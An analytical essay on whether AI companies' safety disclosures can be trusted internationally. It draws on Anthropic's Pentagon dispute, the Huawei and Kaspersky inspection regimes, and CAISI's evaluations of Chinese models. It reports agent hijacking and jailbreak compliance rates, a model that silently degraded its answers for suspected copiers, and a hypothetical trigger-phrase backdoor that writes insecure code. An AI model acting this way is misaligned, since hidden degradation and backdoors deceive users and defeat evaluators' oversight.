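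The refusal also had commercial benefits. Quartz reports that employees and customers had flocked to Anthropic because of Amodei's stance, so backing down might also have lost the company business. This makes the refusal weaker evidence of principle, but Anthropic still defied the Pentagon, even if it did so to please its customers.

### Will and power

Anthropic's refusal showed that it made its own decisions, but the government's punishment showed that the state could try to override them. Both would matter to Beijing because, if American officials asked a company to withhold a bad test result, the result would come out only if the company refused and its refusal succeeded. The table uses invented figures for Beijing's beliefs about one company.

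| What Beijing has seen | Chance the company would refuse | Chance a refusal would succeed | Chance the bad result comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| A costly refusal | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| The refusal and the punishment | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| A court that partly protects the company | 90% | 60% | 54% |

In the third row, the company has almost proved that it thinks independently, yet Beijing trusts it slightly less than at the start. This result depends on the figures. If Beijing thought a refusal would still succeed 45% of the time, the dispute would have left Anthropic a little more credible than before.

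For companies that never refused anything, the effect is worse. Beijing has learned nothing new about whether they would resist, but it has seen what happens to a company that does. In the example, the chance that their bad results come out falls from 40% to 20%. OpenAI, which signed with the Pentagon, is in roughly this position. Anthropic argues in its petition that the appeals court's ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties also warned in a brief that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026).

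Beijing also has to consider what Anthropic refused to do. Its ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans, and it objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that AI is not yet reliable enough for them. When Amodei turned down the Pentagon's final offer, he wrote, "Our strong preference is to continue to serve the Department and our warfighters". A Chinese intelligence analyst could accept that all of this was sincere and still find no sign that Anthropic would resist a request aimed at China. The NSA's tests of Mythos against foreign networks would matter more to that analyst than the contract dispute.

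### What Chinese commentators made of it

The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* reviews Chinese articles from social media and from official and semi-official outlets. The review is qualitative and doesn't give the number of articles or explain how the author chose them.

Many of the commentators enjoyed the spectacle, because Anthropic had spent years warning Washington about China. Several argued that it had brought the trouble on itself. By presenting AI as vital to national security, they reasoned, companies like Anthropic strengthened the state's claim to control it. Some concluded that the state always wins such contests, and cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause training when models reached certain danger thresholds. (Competition with other developers could explain that decision just as well.)

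American officials have long warned that Chinese law can force companies to help the army and the intelligence services. Chinese analysts turned this argument against the United States, asking how far anyone should trust American AI if Washington can compel access to it.

The Atlantic Council article warns that Beijing benefits from making American AI policy look chaotic and American military AI look dangerous. Chinese media therefore had reason to emphasize the punishment, whatever officials privately believed, and little reason to praise the refusal.

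The most informative comment may therefore be one that doesn't fit the official line. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* translates a column from the news site Guancha that attributes both Anthropic's hostility to Chinese companies and its defiance of the Pentagon to the belief that powerful AI is dangerous in anybody's hands. The columnist wrote that Anthropic "draws red lines in both directions". This comes close to calling the company independent, although the same column says that Anthropic has taken part in America's campaign against Chinese technology.

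Most of the commentary ChinaTalk found was less generous. The business outlet TMTPost wrote that idealists who try to balance commerce and ethics will end up "under the wheels of power", and that advanced AI has never had a neutral zone. Many Chinese observers thought China had settled the matter years ago by never pretending that a company could limit how the army uses its products. ChinaTalk adds that some people in China had seen the United States as a place where a safety-minded company could resist the state. The dispute damaged this idea, it says, and Anthropic's punishment seems to have impressed these people more than its refusal did.

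At least one Chinese expert agreed with Anthropic's technical argument. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said that current language models are not predictable or robust enough for either of the uses Anthropic had refused, according to FDDI's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*. Jiang may well have held this view before Anthropic admitted the weakness in its own product.

### A company with a reason to please Washington

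A dispute with the government can also make a company less neutral, because the company then has a relationship to repair. Within a day of Amodei's meeting with Hegseth, Anthropic published accusations that Chinese companies had copied its models. According to ChinaTalk, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr called the accusations a lobbying document, timed to use the Chinese threat to win a contract dispute. If Anthropic did time them for that purpose, the attempt failed within the week.

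Yao Xu and Guo Borui argue this more carefully in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They examine a June essay in which Amodei called for a coalition of democracies, tighter controls on chip exports, and a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. Yao and Guo point out that concern for all of humanity would not stop at the American border, and they read the essay as an attempt to mend relations with the Trump administration. They also see commercial motives, since mandatory testing would burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic.

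Neither 36Kr nor the Fudan scholars had inside evidence of Anthropic's motives. The company had barred Chinese-controlled firms from its products in September 2025, months before the dispute, so its tough stance on China didn't depend on the quarrel with Hegseth. But the break with the Pentagon could make a Chinese reader who shares their suspicion more skeptical of what Anthropic publishes about China.

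There is little sign that the dispute improved Anthropic's standing with Chinese officials. China's foreign ministry dismissed Anthropic's report on Chinese hackers in November 2025, when the company was a Pentagon contractor. In September 2026, more than six months after the Pentagon blacklisted the company, the ministry called Amodei's warning about the dangers of Chinese-developed AI "fearmongering", the Associated Press reported. The comparison is imperfect because Beijing would have attacked such a warning regardless of Amodei's relations with Hegseth.

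*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates an essay by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, that went viral in September. Liu trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply, but he especially does not want Anthropic to control it. He is only one engineer, and he was writing about access rather than honesty. Still, OpenAI was the company that had signed with the Pentagon, so if military contracts were the main source of distrust, one would expect him to object more to OpenAI.

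### The June directive and America's allies

Allied governments worried more about a later event, the Trump administration's order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Shortly before the order, on June 11, Anthropic had apologized because Fable 5, its newest model, had been silently limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy it. The Fudan article says the Commerce Department issued the order on June 12, while Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, places it two days after the apology, on June 13.

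The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic obeyed the order but publicly disputed the reasons for it. Its statement, quoted in the Fudan article, described the government's concern as a possible "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" of Fable 5, meaning a way around the model's safeguards that works only in limited cases. Anthropic added that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made the same ability widely available. The statement served the company's interests, and foreigners couldn't easily check it while the models were off. Yet at least on this point, Anthropic was still free to contradict the government publicly about the danger of a product it could no longer sell, and that is the kind of independence that matters for disclosures.

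The shutdown was brief. The administration had lifted the ban by mid-August, according to the New York Times story on ChinaTechNews, but the story does not explain how Anthropic regained permission. Foreign governments would want to know whether the company promised anything in return, particularly about what it would report and to whom.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned the other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Ferren describes this as a fear of losing access, which has little to do with whether Anthropic tells the truth. Even an honest company may have to cut off a foreign hospital overnight if its government orders it to. Canada could protect itself by keeping a second supplier or running an open model on its own computers, but neither measure would help China decide whether to believe a system card. China also had less access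 to lose, since Anthropic had already restricted Chinese-controlled companies.

The two concerns overlap in the case of Fable 5's hidden limits. Ferren argues that allies will not adopt a model if its developer can silently reduce its performance. Customers of such a developer cannot rely on either the service or the published test scores. Anthropic apparently introduced these limits on its own, so greater independence from Washington would not have prevented them.

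Not all friendly governments want American AI companies to be more independent. Pei-Shiue Hsieh, an analyst at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, worried that China could gain an overwhelming advantage in military AI if other companies copied Anthropic's resistance, according to a ChinaTalk translation. Another Taiwanese writer feared instead that no company would dare to refuse the military again. In Singapore, which is close to both the United States and China, the strategy scholar Chen Liang concluded that advanced AI is inseparable from state power in both countries, according to Singapore Management University. He thinks both will probably require their critical infrastructure to use only domestic models.

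### Does an open lawsuit prove the point?

Drawing on the February events, Duffy argues that if a country wants private companies to lead a technological transformation, trust that those companies are free from government influence is critical. She adds that a safety commitment in a military contract can be trusted only as far as the government is willing to respect the contract.

Her essay is mainly about competition and the rule of law. Applying it to disclosures means assuming that a government willing to ruin a company over contract terms would also punish it for an unwelcome safety report. That is plausible, but Anthropic's public statement in June is slight evidence against it, since the government lifted the ban even though the company had disputed the reasons for it.

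Anthropic's public lawsuit is also evidence of the freedom that Duffy thinks is in danger. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won before a judge who called the designation "illegal and baseless". It lost the other case by a single vote. ChinaTalk quotes a commenter on a Taiwanese stock forum who asked whether DeepSeek's founder would dare tell the Chinese army how it could use his models. The commenter was defending the Pentagon's impatience, but there is a real contrast between what the two firms can say to their militaries.

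Anthropic's lawsuits are strong evidence against the idea that American companies simply repeat what Washington tells them, because nobody would stage a dispute that cost a company billions of dollars and divided the federal courts. The lawsuits are much weaker evidence about secret pressure, since a company can fight in court only over something it is willing and allowed to describe. They also can't show how much pressure other companies resisted, because those that accepted the Pentagon's terms left no court record of a dispute.

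Chinese officials may also not see defiance as a virtue. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times story in The Straits Times, describes an imagined scenario in which Beijing responds to an out-of-control AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. Officials who expect that much control could see a company that defies its own defense ministry as dangerously unsupervised.

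On August 30, three days after Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster set conditions for talks on AI. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the account accused Anthropic of bad behavior and demanded proof that American AI companies are subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. If the post reflected Beijing's position, Chinese officials wanted firmer rules for American companies, and Anthropic's independence from the Pentagon did not meet that demand.

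## Have firms suspected of serving Beijing or Moscow won trust by opening themselves to inspection?

Western governments have long had the same doubts about Chinese and Russian companies that Beijing now has about American ones. Huawei and Kaspersky responded by letting outsiders read their code. No American developer is known to have offered China that much access to its leading AI models. Inspection probably helped keep Huawei in the British market for about a decade, but it did not stop Britain from eventually excluding Huawei or the United States from banning Kaspersky.

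### Huawei's inspectors in Banbury

In November 2010, Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had supplied the British phone company BT for several years, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The center's staff looked for security flaws in the equipment that British networks used. Huawei owned and funded the center and employed its staff.

Members of Parliament's intelligence committee were unhappy when they learned this in 2013. They had assumed that Huawei paid for the center but that GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, ran it. In a passage reprinted in the UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee’s Report of Session 2013-14* (2013), they wrote that a "self-policing arrangement" was highly unlikely to provide enough assurance, "or to be seen to be providing" it. They wanted GCHQ employees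 to do the inspecting.

The government refused because Huawei had nondisclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for anyone who didn't work there. In the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the national security adviser, Kim Darroch, accepted that the arrangement appeared to create conflicts of interest but concluded that Huawei employees would see more than outsiders. He left the inspectors on Huawei's payroll, put GCHQ in charge of choosing their senior managers and recommended an oversight board, which started work in 2014.

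The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired the board. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members were from Huawei, government departments and phone companies. The NCSC decided which products the center examined. Inspectors needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) mentions one recruit who failed the vetting and had to leave. The British government paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering. In 2019 Ernst & Young's only formal finding was that Huawei sometimes delivered equipment and code late.

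In 2018 the inspectors, a staff of 38, evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies. Many were elementary, such as default passwords. Huawei had told its programmers to stop using certain unsafe functions, but in one product some of them had only renamed an unsafe function, giving it a name that began with "SAFE". The board thought that developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

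A more basic problem was that the inspectors could not be sure they were reading the right code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into the binary code that the equipment runs. To show that the two match, an inspector has to compile the source code independently and get an equivalent binary. Huawei's process made this very difficult because it used outdated tools, some of which could produce different results from the same source code, on machines cluttered with files from earlier work. By the end of 2018 the center had succeeded with only one product, in a version that no British phone company could install. An outsider who tests an AI model faces the same difficulty if the developer might be running a different version elsewhere.

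The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Darroch had similarly written in 2013 that genuine design weaknesses or coding errors could explain every flaw found up to then. These statements are fairly credible because British intelligence had no obvious reason to flatter a Chinese company, although GCHQ did have a reason to defend an inspection scheme it had helped to design. They also cover only the flaws inspectors found, and GCHQ had told Parliament that nobody could go through more than a million lines of code and be confident of finding everything. A skilled saboteur would also try to make a deliberate flaw look like carelessness.

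Inspection therefore made Huawei seem less likely to be spying but worse at engineering. The company promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvements, but the board pointed out that similar promises since 2012 had produced no discernible results. Huawei executives sat on the board, which approved this report unanimously.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) again gave only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. According to the board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities the center reported in 2020 and supplied matching source code for eight versions of its products. But the center was still finding so many new problems that the board saw no overall improvement in quality.

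### Why Britain excluded Huawei anyway

In January 2020, with Huawei's bad engineering already on record, Britain decided to let the company stay. It barred Huawei from the sensitive core of 5G networks and limited it to 35% of the outer part, which connects phones to masts. Six months later the government reversed itself. The UK Government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* announced that phone companies could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after December 31, 2020, and had to remove any already installed by the end of 2027.

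The inspectors had found nothing new. In May 2020 the United States had tightened its sanctions to bar chip factories worldwide from using American technology to make chips designed by Huawei. The NCSC thought Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' chips or build an entire chip industry without American tools, which it called "a truly Herculean task". Either way, British inspectors would face unfamiliar products and possibly unfamiliar tools.

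The sanctions also threatened the inspections directly. The Banbury center belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the American sanctions list, so Huawei might have been breaking American law by sending its designs there for inspection.

The oversight board had no part in the decision. The NCSC later insisted that Britain had acted because of the sanctions, not because it couldn't manage the security risk, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei’s overall security practices*. This explanation may be incomplete, because the Trump administration and many Conservative members of Parliament had been pressing for a ban, and the sanctions gave ministers a technical reason to agree. In November 2020 Huawei moved the center into a separate company that was not on the American list, which allowed inspections to continue. The ban remained, but this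 doesn't prove a political motive, because the unfamiliar chips were still a problem.

It is hard to say how much trust the center had earned before then. In 2018 the NCSC warned that it could not mitigate the national security risks of using equipment from ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, even though it was still managing the risks of using Huawei's. The reason it gave, in a letter quoted by Computer Weekly, was that Britain needed some suppliers that the Chinese state could not influence, and its networks already contained a lot of Huawei equipment. That reason had little to do with Huawei's openness, which suggests that Huawei was helped by entering the British market before ZTE as well as by being inspected.

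The government also lost confidence in voluntary arrangements. In *The Telecommunications Security Bill 2020*, the UK Government described informal measures, including the center, as "no longer sufficient" and proposed powers to control risky suppliers by law. Ministers later used those powers to make the 2027 deadline binding, according to the UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued*.

An arrangement between a Chinese company and the British government broke down because of a decision in Washington. The same could happen to any deal that let Chinese evaluators test an American AI model. The Trump administration showed that it could end such access overnight when it barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. It could do so even if the American developer and Beijing were both satisfied with the deal.

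### Kaspersky's transparency centers

Kaspersky is a Moscow company that makes antivirus software, which has to read the files on a computer and updates itself constantly. Kaspersky's products also send suspicious files back to the company for analysis, so a Russian spy agency that controlled the company could use the software to steal documents. In September 2017 the American government ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's software.

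Kaspersky responded with a program called the Global Transparency Initiative. In May 2018 it announced that it would store customers' data in Switzerland and open a "transparency center" in Zurich, where outsiders could inspect its source code. An independent organization would supervise access to the data, and the company told Fortune (2018) that anyone with concerns could have the access logs reviewed. It later began processing data from customers in more than a dozen Asian countries at two Zurich data centers, according to its *Global Transparency Initiative status update*. When it opened its fifth transparency center, in Canada, it announced that it had closed its data-processing operations in Russia (Computer Weekly's *Kaspersky shuts down data-processing activities in Russia*).

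Kaspersky lets visitors to the centers compile its software from the source code and compare the result with the version it distributes to the public. Huawei's inspectors struggled for years to do the same with Huawei's software.

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department nevertheless banned Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States, and from late September barred it from updating existing customers' programs. The department was concerned that Russia could order Kaspersky to hand over data, install malicious code or withhold updates, and concluded that only a ban would deal with this risk. Kaspersky complained that the department had relied on geopolitics and theoretical concerns instead of examining its products.

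Both sides had a point. The department's argument didn't depend on finding malicious code, so a clean inspection could not have refuted it. But antivirus software is unusually hard to clear by inspection, because the maker may change it several times a day, and inspecting one version reveals little about a later update that a spy agency might order. Moving the data to Zurich changed which country's police could seize the servers, but many of the people who wrote the updates still lived in Russia.

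Kaspersky's program has kept growing elsewhere. The company's 2023 list had nine centers, including one in Woburn, Massachusetts. Its current list has 13, in cities such as Riyadh, Seoul and Rome, and none in the United States. The host countries at least allow the company to operate, though that doesn't mean their governments trust it. They may also have less reason than the United States to fear Russian spying, or fewer alternatives to its products.

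### Microsoft opens Windows to China

Microsoft, an American firm, faced suspicion from the Chinese government, which it wanted to keep using Windows. In February 2003 it signed an agreement that gave a state testing body, the China Information Technology Security Certification Center, controlled access to the Windows source code. According to Microsoft (2003), officials could read the code online with a smart card, visit the company's headquarters and discuss projects with its security experts, all free of charge. Russia, Britain and NATO had joined the same program a month earlier. The Chinese body's director, Wu Shizhong, called the agreement "a great step forward".

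That September the testing body opened a laboratory in Beijing for reading the code. Microsoft's *China Information Technology Security Certification Center Source Code Review Lab Opened* (2003) lists seven Chinese partners that gained access through it, including a security ministry's research institute. This access made the checking more thorough, but anyone checking that source code is safe could also find flaws to exploit. An AI developer that let a rival test its strongest model for cyberattack skills would take a similar risk.

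Microsoft's openness did not earn lasting trust. In May 2014 China's central procurement agency excluded Windows 8 from new government computers, and ten years later Chinese investigators accused Microsoft of helping American agencies invent the Volt Typhoon hacking group. The 2014 exclusion followed Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, which described how the NSA obtained data from Microsoft and other companies. Inspecting the Windows source code could not have resolved that concern, because the code shows what the software does on a user's computer, but not what Microsoft gives the American government from its own servers.

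### The case against Chinese AI firms

Western officials now worry about Chinese AI developers for much the same reasons. They often point to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work and to keep what they know about it secret. NCSC (2020) cited the law as one reason to treat Huawei as a high-risk supplier, since Beijing could use the law to order the company to harm Britain. The secrecy requirement matters most for disclosures, because a company that had received such an order could not admit it.

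The law requires only cooperation that is itself lawful, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he would refuse to spy on customers. It is hard to give his promise much weight because, while Anthropic could sue the Pentagon and win one of its two cases, a Chinese company has no comparably independent court in which to fight China's security services.

Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese government also encourages companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces. A civilian laboratory's work could therefore reach the army without any secret order. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services. American developers have an equally direct route to their own military through their Pentagon contracts. A bigger difference between the two countries is that Chinese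 firms can do little if they want to refuse.

### What CAISI found

CAISI, the American government's testing unit, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some private. CAISI reported that:

- The best American model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best.
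- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.
- With a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

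The Commerce Department didn't present this as a neutral test. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", announced that "American AI dominates" and warned that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. A reader in Beijing had good reason to expect an unflattering result and would have learned little from the press release. The measurements could still be right, and using DeepSeek's most secure model for the security tests was fair to the company.

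CAISI's next evaluation, in December 2025, was plainer. It tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on eight capability benchmarks and for censorship in four languages. The model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. The scores in CAISI's own table are more favorable than that summary. Kimi scored 50.5% to DeepSeek's 36.7% on one cybersecurity benchmark, though the two tied on another, and it narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on one mathematics test. Because CAISI published the scores, readers can check its summary and disagree with it.

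The May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most careful of the three. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind.

To get this number, CAISI used a method from school testing. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI estimated the abilities that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then rescaled them so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Opus's odds of solving a given task were therefore about three times DeepSeek's, and GPT-5.5's were more than 12 times DeepSeek's.

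| Benchmark | Access to the questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | A few outside parties | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software) | Not public | 44% | 60% | 78% |

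DeepSeek's model averages almost the same as Opus on the three public tests in the table, but it is 16 or 17 points behind on the two private ones. DeepSeek may have trained the model on the public questions or very similar ones, or the private tests may measure skills that the model lacks. There is no sign that the company invented its figures. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, which also confirmed that CAISI was running the model properly. The results DeepSeek reported were apparently accurate, but its report left out the kinds of test on which the model did worst.

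CAISI took some precautions against the same suspicion. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones that favored DeepSeek. In September it had found an American model 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best, but it later reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, even though its parent department had boasted of American dominance.

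CAISI's July 2026 assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, carried out with Britain's AI Security Institute, covered only cyberattacks. Involving a second agency makes a careless or invented result less likely, but Beijing would probably not regard a close American ally as an independent check.

### What open weights change

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking are open-weight models, so CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 on rented cloud computers without DeepSeek's cooperation. A laboratory in Brazil or India could do the same to check CAISI's findings.

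Such a laboratory could not repeat every test, because CAISI keeps PortBench's questions private to stop developers from training on them. That makes the results harder for outsiders to check, and DeepSeek did worst on the private tests. But another laboratory could write its own private questions and give them to the same model. If it also found a large gap between public and private scores, nobody would have to rely on CAISI's or DeepSeek's word.

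Open weights also solve a problem that Huawei's inspectors could not, because someone who downloads a model can test the exact file they will use. This doesn't apply to people who use DeepSeek's own app, since the company may run a different version there. A downloaded copy can run without sending any data to China. Its owner also decides whether to install updates, so a future order from Beijing could not change the copy. Neither Huawei nor Kaspersky could offer customers that control, because network equipment and antivirus software become unsafe without regular updates from the maker.

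However, a government order could have reached the developer before release. Model weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code. If a developer had trained a model to write insecure software whenever a rare phrase appeared, ordinary tests would probably miss it, because testers can't try every phrase. The weights also don't reveal what data the company trained on, why it made the choices it did, or what else it has built. A foreign defense ministry could test every public DeepSeek model and still not know whether the company had given a stronger one only to the Chinese army.

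Open weights have done more to win over users than to win over governments. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and in the same announcement Lutnick warned against relying on them. Many of those users may simply have wanted a free model, so the figure is weak evidence of trust.

China cannot check American claims in the same way. The US government can test China's best public models on its own computers. OpenAI has released some open-weight models, including one that CAISI used for comparison, but the strongest American models are closed, so the Chinese government has to use them through services that their owners can alter or shut off.

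### Present flaws and future orders

A government that buys a foreign product needs it to be safe now and to remain safe for as long as it is in use. Suppose British officials had thought there was a 70% chance that a Huawei product contained no sabotage, and a 60% chance that Beijing would never successfully order the company to misuse it later. They would then have put the chance that the product would stay safe at 42%. A thorough inspection that raised the first figure to 95% would have raised the overall chance only to 57%. Even a perfect inspection could not have raised it above 60%. (These figures are invented.)

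The NCSC's criteria for a high-risk supplier reflect this. Some of them, such as the quality of a company's engineering, are things that inspectors can examine and the company can improve. Others concern its home country:

- whether the state can influence the company, formally or informally
- whether the state has offensive cyber capabilities that it might use against Britain
- whether domestic security laws allow the state to direct the company in ways that conflict with British law

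A Chinese official who applied the same three tests to OpenAI or Google, with China in Britain's place, would probably answer yes to all of them. Both companies have Pentagon contracts, the NSA is one of the world's most capable hacking agencies, and the US government showed in June 2026 that it could make a developer cut off foreign customers. Neither company could change those answers by opening its laboratories to Chinese inspectors, or even by giving up its military contracts, because both would still be subject to American law.

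In January 2020, Britain allowed Huawei to remain a supplier although it did not fully trust the company. It kept Huawei out of the places where a hostile order would do the most damage and required phone companies to use other suppliers as well. Beijing could treat American disclosures with similar caution. It could accept a test result for a model its own experts had examined, without assuming anything about the next model, and avoid any decision that would be disastrous if the American company were later ordered to mislead Beijing.

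## Does government partnership make disclosures more reliable, and for whom?

The U.S. government's control over American companies makes Beijing suspicious, but it also allows Washington to catch a company in a lie. When a developer works closely with its government, officials have run the model themselves, can demand the company's records and can prosecute its executives. If those officials want the company to tell the truth, its reports ought to be more reliable than an independent firm's.

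The most obvious advantage of partnership is testing. CAISI gets unreleased models with their safeguards off, so it can compare what a company publishes with what the model does. Audits are less useful. The Pentagon hired OpenAI through an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract exempt from most procurement rules. Under 10 U.S.C. § 4022, Congress's auditors can usually examine the records of companies that receive more than $5 million this way. They would mainly look at money and performance, though an auditor who saw internal test results might notice if the published results looked better.

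A government can also make promises that companies can't. A company's board can drop a voluntary limit, but a limit written into law binds current and future boards and the company's competitors.

### The chemical industry's example

Governments already answer to each other for private companies under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The treaty covers ordinary factories because they make chemicals that a weapons program could use. An American company that makes certain chemicals above a set amount must declare this to the Commerce Department. The US government passes the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which can send inspectors to the factory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, a company that refuses to let them in faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000, before adjustments for inflation.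 A knowing refusal can lead to a year in prison.

Because China also belongs to the convention, its officials rely on the American government's legal power over Dow and DuPont, and on international inspectors who can find out whether the government uses that power. They don't have to decide whether they trust the companies themselves.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, mentions the OPCW's inspections as a precedent and proposes a similar division of labor. Developers would tell their own government about large training runs in advance, report how they protect their models, account for the use of their data centers, and share the results of safety tests. An international agency would check that each government enforced these rules. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips.

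However, the chemical precedent is incomplete because the 1998 law let the president deny any inspection that might threaten national security (22 U.S.C. § 6727) and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Arms control specialists objected that the treaty contains no such exception. Congress might well demand the same exception for AI, most obviously to protect a secret military model.

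### Lies to the government and lies to the world

American law punishes some lies to the government much more severely than it punishes lies to everyone else.

| Law | Statements it covers | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|
| False-statements law, 18 U.S.C. § 1001 | Knowing lies about matters before the federal government | Fines and up to five years in prison |
| False Claims Act, 31 U.S.C. § 3729 | False claims for federal money | Three times the government's loss, plus a sum for each claim |
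| Federal Trade Commission Act, 15 U.S.C. § 45 | Deceptive statements in commerce, including some that mislead foreign customers | Usually an order to stop, with fines for breaking it |
| Securities Exchange Act, 15 U.S.C. § 78j(b), and SEC Rule 10b-5 | Misleading statements connected with buying or selling shares | Fines, investors' lawsuits, prison for willful fraud |
| California's SB 53 | False or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from frontier models | Up to $1 million per violation |

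The first two laws in the table protect the US government, and the next two protect customers and investors. A foreign ministry that reads a system card is usually neither a customer nor an investor, so it benefits from these laws only if the lie that misled it also misled someone they protect.

California's law comes closest to covering statements to the world, because it prohibits false claims about catastrophic risk no matter who reads them. Only the state's attorney general can sue, so the law's enforcer is also outside the federal government. But the law lets companies protect US national security by redacting the documents they must publish. They have to explain these redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. Foreign readers can therefore often tell that something is missing, but not what it is.

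Sending a disclosure through the US government changes which law applies. If an AI company told Beijing in a blog post that a rogue agent had accessed only one network, and knew this was false, it would probably not be committing a federal crime unless it also misled investors or customers. If it told the same lie to CAISI, and CAISI passed it on to Beijing, the executives responsible could go to prison. This is a strong argument for an official incident channel, because a company's report would then carry a penalty for lying that the company could not credibly create alone.

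These laws are much weaker against silence. Courts generally treat concealment as a crime under § 1001 only if the person had a legal duty to disclose. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission, as opposed to a half-truth. Federal testing doesn't fill this gap because it is opt-in (*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*, 2026). A company can decline the tests and publish nothing about a model without making a false statement.

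### When does honesty pay?

Since Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime, economists have compared what offenders gain with the punishment they can expect. A company that cares only about money tells the truth when p × F is greater than g, where p is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and g is the gain from lying.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company gains 10 by hiding a bad test result and faces a penalty of 30 if caught. If outsiders would catch the lie 20% of the time, the expected penalty is 6, so the company lies. If government testers raise the chance of detection to 60%, the expected penalty is 18, so the company tells the truth. The company does better by telling the truth once the chance of detection exceeds one in three, or one in four if getting caught also means losing the 10 it gained.

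Legislators could get the same result without better testing if they raised the penalty above 50. For frontier developers, though, some existing penalties look tiny. Quartz put Anthropic's annual revenue at $20 billion, or about $385 million a week. A lie that kept a model on the market for an extra week could bring in hundreds of times California's maximum fine for a single violation, so the fine might not deter it even if detection were certain. Investors' lawsuits could cost a company much more than that fine, and so could defrauding the government. A company that obtained a whole $200 million Pentagon contract by fraud might owe $600 million in triple damages.

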